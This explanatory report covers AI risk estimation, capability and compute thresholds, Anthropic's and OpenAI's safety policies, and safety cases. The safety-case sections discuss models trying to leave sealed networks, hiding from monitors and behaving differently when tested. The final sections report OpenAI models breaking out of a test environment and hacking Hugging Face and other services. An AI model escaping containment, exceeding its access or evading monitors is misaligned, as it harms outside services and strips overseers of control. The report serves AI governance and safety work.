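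The insurer can therefore raise its estimate by half without changing any figure in the table. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume that factors are independent, though this is rarely justified. Modelling the connections between factors is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

Both averages are higher than the best guess of $90 million, because the bad surprises are larger than the good ones. If the insurer's risk tolerance is $100 million a year, the best guess makes the risk look acceptable, but both averages are over the limit.

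### SaferAI's estimates for cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of this kind, built in a project led by SaferAI. The scenarios range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state stealing secrets. The models use the same four factors, but break the chance of success into steps, such as entering a network, moving through it and locking the files.

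An attacker has to complete every step, so the hardest one matters most. If three steps have success rates of 90%, 90% and 10%, the whole attack works about 8% of the time. Making the two easy steps certain to succeed would raise this only to 10%, but help that raised the hard step's success rate to 30% would raise it to about 24%.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses in a world where AI gives criminals no useful help. Even this took much guesswork. For ransomware attacks on small firms, they assumed that about 700 criminal crews worked with eight ransomware services, and that 200 of these crews were teams of about ten people. They assumed that 40% of those teams attacked firms of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups. Other plausible assumptions gave them a range of one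 to 40.

Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI would change each factor. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part. The experts looked at hacking problems from two standard tests and estimated what criminals could do with an AI system that could solve each problem. They discussed their reasons as a group and revised their estimates. This took so much work that the experts covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

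Finally, a computer drew figures at random from the experts' estimates, multiplied them together and repeated this many times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible losses instead of a single total. Each draw used one expert's figures throughout, so a pessimistic expert's estimates stayed together.

The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's invoice fraud. AI that could solve every problem in the two tests would increase losses further. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which artificially lowered the averages.

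The simulated experts may have been too optimistic in general. In the scenario that both the simulated and human experts covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70% lower, and the human experts sometimes predicted an increase in total losses more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

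Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Their models assume that criminals have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't improve their security in response. The models also cover AI systems from a year before GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. They are still useful because their assumptions are explicit, so an expert who thinks the 29% figure is wrong can replace it and see how the total changes.

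### Why other risks are harder to estimate

Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to estimate because some records of past attacks exist. Catastrophic risks have no such record, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, so nobody can check a model of AI takeover the way an insurer checks a flood model against past floods.

Test results don't fill this gap. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a small change in a question's wording can alter a model's score, and that later users may have better tools than the testers had or let the model make more attempts. Real tasks also have vaguer goals than tests do, and often involve other people and AI systems. Estimating the risk that remains after safeguards is even harder, because many safeguards are too new to have a track record.

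Many companies avoid estimating the total risk and ask only how much risk a new model adds. They use different baselines for this comparison, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose each new model causes 10% more harm than the one before. Each looks acceptable compared with the previous one, but after ten releases the harm is about 2.6 times as great.

There is no agreed way to add up different kinds of harm, such as money lost to fraud, deaths in an epidemic, and violations of people's rights through discrimination. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

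Ziosi and colleagues sort these problems by cause, which helps show who could solve them. Scientists still disagree about how to model risks that affect one another. Established methods offer little help with combining test results, incident reports and records of how people use a model. But comparisons shift mostly because people don't apply what they already know, and companies could probably fix that by agreeing on a common starting point.

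### Dangers that nobody has listed

All these estimates concern dangers that somebody has thought of. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that AI companies make far too little allowance for dangers nobody has thought of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the essay, but the views in it are the writers' own.

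AI development has been compared to walking through a minefield, where people have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the ones they still can't detect. Collman and colleagues reviewed versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. They found that most made some attempt to avoid known dangers but did very little about unknown ones.

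Meta considered a danger only if it could identify how that danger might lead to catastrophe, but failing to find a path doesn't prove that none exists. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that Anthropic would need to show that the risk was small. They also criticise companies for treating a low test score as proof that a model lacks an ability, when a test can show only the minimum a model can do.

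The petroleum industry handles unexpected dangers better, according to Collman and colleagues. It often counts a risk as "Known" only after someone has formally documented it and managers have accepted it or made a plan to reduce it. Other risks count as "Unknown", even if an engineer has worried about them for years. After an accident or a near miss, investigators try to turn unknown risks into known ones.

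AI companies could copy this procedure now. It would help when one employee has noticed a danger that managers haven't, but much less when nobody has imagined the danger. Like LeCun's trial and error, it relies on accidents being small enough to learn from.

### Margins, open-ended tests and near-miss reports

A safety margin can protect people from a danger that nobody has identified. Engineers once gave bridges extra supports because they couldn't calculate loads precisely. Under the European Union's code of practice, AI developers should leave a margin for abilities that a model gains after testing or that the tests miss, and for safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that, as of February 2026, companies often failed to include one.

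Some old bridges failed despite their extra supports, in ways their builders had not considered. For example, the metal became brittle or the wind shook the structure apart. A safety margin helps most when the surprise is a worse version of a danger people expected.

Open-ended testing, which Campos and colleagues also recommend, is better at finding new kinds of danger. AISI, for example, uses cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks for practising attacks. Such tests are slow and expensive, and no developer can try every setting.

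Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Jackson and colleagues note that there are few documented cases in AI. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity discourages companies from reporting them. Airlines were also reluctant to share information with their regulator, so NASA runs a separate reporting system for aviation. The workshop's participants wanted an independent body to do the same for AI and suggested legal protection for people who report dangers in good faith.

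Incident reports can also give a company a rough idea of how much its list of risks leaves out. If it investigates 40 incidents and finds that 10 happened in ways it had not listed, it should expect the list to miss many of next year's incidents too.

### The dispute over numbers

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, including risk from unlisted dangers. They argue that even "a 5% chance of catastrophe by routes we haven't anticipated" would be useful, because a 20% chance and a 0.2% chance should lead to very different decisions. They suspect that companies avoid such estimates because an honest one would make further development look reckless.

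Murray and colleagues argue that using numbers helps experts see where they disagree. Two people can both call a risk "moderate" without noticing that one means 1% and the other means 20%. There is also a precedent for basing numbers on judgement, since the US nuclear regulator uses experts' estimates to assess power plants (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025).

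The main objection to numerical estimates is that they can look more reliable than they are. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and encourage people to compare risks that have little in common. Adding steps to a model can make this worse, because each step needs another figure that may be a guess. But a company that calls a risk "acceptable" without giving numbers has still made assumptions about its likelihood and severity, and outsiders can't check those assumptions if the company hasn't stated them.

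How accurate an estimate has to be depends on what people use it for. In the ransomware example, suppose a security measure costs $5 million a year and halves the chance that an attack succeeds. At the lowest estimate of $20 million, it would prevent $10 million in losses, so it is worth buying at that estimate or at the highest, $480 million. The insurer would need much better figures to decide whether the total is below $100 million.

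Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. If the models give different estimates of the total loss but all rank the same safeguard as most helpful, that safeguard is a reasonable place to start. The totals are often best treated as minimums, because every model leaves some dangers out. A low total is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is safe.

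## Thresholds that trigger action

A developer needs to decide what to do about a risk as well as estimate it. Companies often promise to act if a model becomes dangerous, but outsiders can't check that promise unless the company states what it will measure, what value will trigger action, and what it will then do. Without those specifics, a company with a product to sell will be tempted to decide that the danger hasn't arrived yet.

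### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

Suppose a developer sets its risk tolerance for a new model at no more than $10 million a year in added ransomware losses to small firms. Nobody can measure the added loss before release, so the developer needs an indicator it can measure, such as the share of problems the model solves on a hacking test.

To connect test scores to losses, the developer has people attack a practice network with and without help from several existing models. It then compares each model's test score with the increase in the attackers' success rate. It expects criminals to make 10,000 attempts a year with the new model's help, and each success to cost the victim $250,000.

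| Score on the hacking test | Increase in attackers' success rate | Added yearly loss without safeguards | Share of the loss that safeguards must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 percentage points | $5 million | None |
| 30% | 0.4 points | $10 million | None |
| 40% | 1 point | $25 million | 60% |
| 60% | 4 points | $100 million | 90% |

*All figures are invented.*

A model that scores 30% would use up the whole tolerance for losses. A model that scores 60% would add $100 million in losses, so the safeguards would have to prevent 90% of them. The increase in the success rate is the least certain figure. If the experiment missed half of the model's effect, this model would add $200 million in losses, and the safeguards would have to prevent 95% of them.

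The developer has to start work on stronger safeguards well before the model scores 60%. Criminals may find better ways to use the model than the testers did, so suppose the test can understate the model's ability by 10 points. The safeguards then have to be working when the model scores 50%. If they take four months to build and scores rise by five points a month, the developer has to start building at 30%, six months before the score reaches 60%.

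The plan also has to measure safeguards in a way that matches how criminals behave, including their repeated attempts. If a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, a criminal who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one request through. That filter may not be enough for a model that scores 60%.

### Thresholds on risk, capability and computing power

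The $10 million limit in this example is a threshold on risk, and the 60% score is a threshold on capability. Nuclear regulators use risk thresholds directly. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, American operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year and that the chance of a large release of radioactivity is below 1 in a million. British regulators rely less on fixed numbers and require operators to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. In both countries, a public agency decides what is acceptable and the operator has to prove that its plant is safe enough, whereas AI developers mostly do both jobs themselves.

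A risk threshold concerns what people care about, and the same limit can apply to very different products. But nobody can yet calculate most AI risks with any confidence, so a company could meet the limit by choosing optimistic assumptions.

Most safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds because developers can test for capabilities. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. This is much more specific than "dangerous", but people can still disagree about how much help is significant.

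A threshold on computing power is the easiest to apply. The developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, and a model can't change the figure by behaving differently. But computing power is a poor guide to danger. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took far less, and they included models that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 uses the 10²⁶ figure to define a frontier model, so a law of this kind could miss some of the most capable models.

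Compute thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve. At the rate assumed for the MIRI treaty, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years.

The three measures work better together. A government can use a computing-power threshold, if it is low enough, to decide which models need testing. Developers can use the test results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a risk tolerance gives them a reason to set the capability threshold at 60% rather than 80%.

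### Fixing the action before the evidence arrives

A town beside a river can decide in advance to evacuate whenever the water reaches five metres, without knowing when the next flood will come or how to prevent it. The if-then commitments that Karnofsky promoted in 2024 apply the same idea to AI. People agree now on what they will do if certain evidence appears later, while they have time to think and no particular product is at stake.

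Thresholds can fail if nobody notices that a model has crossed one. Anthropic admitted in its October 2024 review of its policy's first year that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but real attackers would have good reason to use those techniques.

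A safety margin is supposed to cover such mistakes. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin that covered a sixfold increase in scale, but the company found that its methods couldn't confidently establish one. It replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate how further training and research would improve the model. The new requirement better reflects the limits of the science, but it gives outsiders less to check.

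Test results can also be ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

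That was a sensible way to handle doubt, but Anthropic gave up little by doing it. If crossing the threshold had meant withdrawing a profitable model, the company would have had a strong incentive to trust its own favourable judgement. A commitment therefore needs a rule for unclear results, such as treating the threshold as crossed until the company can show otherwise. Someone other than the product's managers needs to apply that rule.

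A threshold is hardest to act on when the promised safeguard does not exist. If a town plans to close a flood barrier that nobody has built, it can only evacuate when the water rises. An AI company in the same position has to stop, accept the risk or change its promise. Anthropic's policy is an example of how difficult that choice is.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It also agreed to appoint an officer to oversee the policy.

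That same year, critics who compared the policy with international risk-management standards argued that it was risk management done wrong. They mainly objected that Anthropic had set thresholds on capabilities without first saying how much risk it would accept. Suppose a company must act once most biology graduates could build a weapon with its model's help. Without a stated risk tolerance, nobody can tell whether it would be acceptable for one graduate in ten to be able to do so. The critics also found no systematic search for dangers that the company had not listed.

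These critics particularly disliked the idea that a careful company might continue despite the danger to keep less careful rivals from overtaking it. They thought Anthropic had adopted only a weak form of this exception, but pointed out that every company can think of itself as the careful one. They wanted an independent body to choose forecasters and risk experts, who would estimate the chance of a catastrophe from models at ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's safety levels.

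A capability threshold does need a reason behind it. In the ransomware example, the 60% score would be arbitrary without the $10 million limit. Anthropic may not have been able to give a credible figure in 2023, when even the tests were new, but it could have published a rough estimate and explained how uncertain the estimate was.

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Some changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could significantly speed up AI research, and it now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of relying on a fixed set of tests.

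Other changes loosened Anthropic's policy. The company extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months of improvements to six, because staff had been rushing the tests to meet the deadline. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help now triggered only further tests and faster preparation instead of stronger safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought the levels of this ability it had chosen were dangerous enough to need more. The company also stopped listing many of the specific safeguards it would use and instead described the result they had to achieve.

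Anthropic made two small revisions to its policy in 2025. In March, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and dropped its promise to design the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May, it decided that its next level of security, ASL-3, need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the biological danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still required a model that passed a threshold to have the corresponding safeguards before normal deployment.

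### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a very different one, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest requirements, such as protecting models from well-resourced attackers once AI can automate research, are in the industry-wide part, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

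Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Under version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic must delay development or deployment in two situations. Both involve what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

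| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much |

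These rules don't cover the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it has not promised to. That is hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's rewrite of its policy broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. The rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic reported that it was struggling to rule out having reached its threshold for AI research. Nothing shows that this difficulty caused the rewrite, but an if-then commitment is worth little if a company can rewrite it just as it is about to apply.

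Anthropic's argument about competitors still has some merit. Pausing alone might achieve little, and a promise that the company would abandon under pressure could give people false confidence. But the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors. The argument is a better reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, as Anthropic does, than to give up the one rule that already existed.

In return, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that describes how it chose which dangers to study, how much risk remains after its safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other developers, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals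 and grades its own progress, though it does not treat the goals as firm commitments.

This answers part of the 2023 criticism. The reports cover all the remaining risk instead of only listing abilities, and the public can read most of them. But the policy still sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so readers have no fixed limit to compare Anthropic's estimates with. The exception for competitors, which the critics wanted removed, is now the reason for the policy's whole structure.

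Later revisions in 2026 tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May, it changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to match the danger more closely. In July, it agreed to disclose every redaction in its public reports, but it also stopped guaranteeing an unredacted copy to all staff with regular clearance and instead required that at least 200 people receive one. Anthropic said that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

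### A threshold met by forecast

The threshold for automating AI research has caused Anthropic the most trouble. Under the July version, the company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI helps to double the rate at which models improve.

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, the company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, which has the effect of nine times as much computing power. Two such years would have the effect of 81 times as much, so the company would have to achieve that 81-fold increase in one year.

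This is a demanding standard. If computing power still grew only threefold in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient instead of three times, which is three normal years of improvement in one. AI that only doubled the speed of algorithmic progress would bring total growth to 27-fold, well short of 81-fold. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant doubling the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity might have a much smaller effect.

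The July revision also excluded from the threshold the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress, such as growth in computing power, slow down enough that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic wants to detect the point at which AI development begins to accelerate itself, and it concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". A drawback of the exclusion is that a company could depend on AI for most of its research, with all the opportunities for sabotage that this creates, and still be below the threshold.

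On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the company can either observe or expect the required doubling. The evaluator METR had published its own estimate of the acceleration five days earlier.

Acting on a forecast makes sense when safeguards take time to build, because a company that waited until it had watched its progress double for a year might have little time left to prepare. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and a less cautious company with the same data could have predicted that the threshold was still years away.

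Under the policy, crossing this threshold calls for Anthropic to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematically test how its models behave. The company also has to submit its risk reports to outside review, but the announcement did not require it to stop. Anthropic had already started some of the security projects by April.

It is less clear whether the November announcement triggers Anthropic's promises to delay. Those promises apply to highly capable models that the company has developed or is about to develop, and the announcement concerned models it expected in the future. Even if those models count, the promises would require a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that all of them were careful. Under the 2024 policy, the company would have needed adequate safeguards before training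 or deploying a model that could cause a catastrophe, whatever its competitors were doing.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Limits that every developer observes would remove Anthropic's main reason for not stopping alone. OpenAI called for common measurements in September 2026, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, and went further in November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that companies could share in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

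Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the actual next word a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words each time. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2. A lower loss means better predictions, and usually a more capable model.

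Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, while existing ways of checking a model's intentions become less reliable. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. After passing that limit, they could set another.

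Pachocki's limit is an unusual if-then commitment because it would apply even if nobody knew which abilities to look for. Most safety frameworks specify which safeguards a company should add after it finds a dangerous ability, but this limit also offers some protection against dangers that no one has listed.

But companies can't directly compare their published numbers. Davidmanheim points out that models read text in pieces called tokens, and that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. Their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.75, so the second appears much closer to a limit of 0.7, although it is no more capable. Developers could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing every model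 on the same text.

A more basic problem is that loss covers only part of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. He noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and keep making its models better at hacking. Pachocki allows for this by proposing that the limits also use other measurements.

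On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate, starting with evidence that people could monitor the model well enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

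The proposal does not give a value for the first threshold or describe the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.7 is a forecast of when new abilities will appear, and he did not propose it as the limit. OpenAI may have good reasons to negotiate the number with its competitors instead of announcing it alone. But until they agree on one, no company can break the commitment, and none has to change its plans. They also need to decide who will judge the evidence and who can order a developer to stop.

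## Safeguards, the evidence that they work, and the power to stop

A company that finds a dangerous ability in one of its models will have little time to argue about procedure, so its plan should already name the safeguard, describe the evidence that would show it works, state how much risk will remain and who accepts it, and give somebody the authority to stop the work. The managers of a road tunnel, for example, might plan to clear the air with fans once smoke reaches a certain density. They would test the fans every month, accept a small chance that the fans fail during a fire, and let the controller on duty close the tunnel without asking the company that collects the tolls.

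OpenAI had written down answers to most of these points before 2026, and events that year forced the company to use them.

### What OpenAI promised in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for misuse needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

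OpenAI relies on a Safeguards Report for evidence that its safeguards work. Staff list the ways severe harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, explain how well the safeguard works and assess the remaining risk. They consider malicious users and misaligned models separately, because a defence against one may be useless against the other. For example, training a model to refuse criminals' requests does little to prevent it from doing something harmful that nobody requested. For a misaligned model, staff might instead argue that it can't carry out long tasks alone, that monitors would catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage.

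Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" this risk. The company's top leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Google DeepMind relies on corporate councils.

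OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of it is acceptable. One executive might tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance and another might insist on 1 in a million, and outsiders couldn't show that either had broken the company's promise. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have to announce the change and remain more careful than the competitor. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and the people who would suffer the harm have no part in that judgement.

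If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not specified any, but it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before building one. Promises to halt were common by then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three developers' policies and finds conditions for stopping in all of them. The three companies had said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

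### How a safety case works

A safety case is a more demanding way to present the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Good test results are not enough without an explanation of why they mean that the system is safe.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on programming tasks inside a sealed computer network. It is willing to accept a 1 in 5,000 chance that the model damages an outside computer during the run. Its safety case might look like this:

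| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The chance of damage to an outside computer is at most 1 in 5,000 | The three sub-claims together |
| Sub-claim | The chance that the model seriously tries to leave the network is at most 10% | Its behaviour in smaller training runs |
| Sub-claim | An attempt succeeds at most 1% of the time | Testers tried 300 times and always failed |
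| Sub-claim | If an attempt succeeds, staff fail to stop the model in time at most 10% of the time | Surprise drills with an older model |
| Rebuttal | A model able to leave the network may also be able to hide from the monitors | The drills used a weaker model |

*All figures are invented.*

Multiplying the three figures gives a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is within the limit. The testers' 300 failed attempts don't justify a figure much lower than 1%, because if attempts succeeded 1% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of 300 failures in a row.

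The rebuttal matters more, because if staff would miss a very capable model half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 2,000 and the top claim fails. The developer then has to test its monitors against stronger models, improve the barrier or cancel the run. To support the claim by improving the barrier alone, it would have to show that at most 0.4% of attempts succeed, which would take about 750 failed attempts in a row.

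If the developer manages this, the residual risk is 1 in 5,000 per run, and a named person has to accept it. That person also needs to know how many runs the limit covers, because over 50 runs the chance of damage in at least one is about 1%.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies start producing safety cases and share what they learn. It also suggested that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with any future regulation.

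### Why aviation and nuclear methods do not transfer directly

Safety cases come from industries in which engineers understand their products much better than AI developers understand their models. An aircraft maker knows what each part does, can measure how often it fails, and can draw on years of flights by the same design. Nobody can yet break down a language model's reasoning into parts that are understood this well. Further training can also give a model abilities it lacked when the developer wrote the safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

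A worn bolt doesn't hold better because an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Nuclear operators also answer to a public regulator, while AI developers mostly judge their own work.

Some parts of an AI safety case, such as showing that a network barrier holds, are closer to ordinary engineering than others. Testers can attack the barrier without knowing anything about the model's intentions, though they need to be about as good at hacking as the model is. So for now, developers can probably make a stronger argument about what a model can reach than about what it will do.

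### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and wanted structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. OpenAI had already paused training twice that year, and the second pause was still in force.

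According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents have to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it for problems. Staff should look for training tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened.

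Someone then checks the safety case for flaws and writes a dissenting report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must reply to the report. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

Individual vetoes catch more mistakes than a majority vote would. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they work independently, at least one will object 78% of the time, but a majority will object only 35% of the time. Vetoes also block more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one safe run in ten, a single veto will stop 27% of safe runs and a majority vote about 3%. OpenAI's choice of individual vetoes makes sense if a missed flaw is much worse than a delay.

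In practice the reviewers won't be independent, because they read the same safety case and work for the same company. The dissenting report can help with the first problem by giving them all a contrary argument, but they will still share an employer. Auditors and the board's safety committee can inspect the case, but nobody outside OpenAI has a veto.

The senior leader in charge of a run is personally accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI should also have a procedure for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

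Under OpenAI's guidelines, researchers would experiment on the training process after a serious incident to find the cause. The company would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings when the investigation ended. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect and expected to revise them in the following weeks.

The guidelines turn the power to stop into a routine part of training. They cover residual risk less fully, since a reviewer can approve a run without stating what chance of harm is acceptable.

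### OpenAI's framework under stress

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research that let them run code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains.

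Several outside experts thought the models must already have reached Critical. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical safeguards before continuing. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the framework supported Calvin but saw room for argument, because the threshold mentions unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this incident may not have been severe enough.

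On 7 August, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that Astra, a model that had played no part in the July incident, might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

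On 18 August, the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued while staff tested the safeguards and looked for more evidence that the models were behaving as intended.

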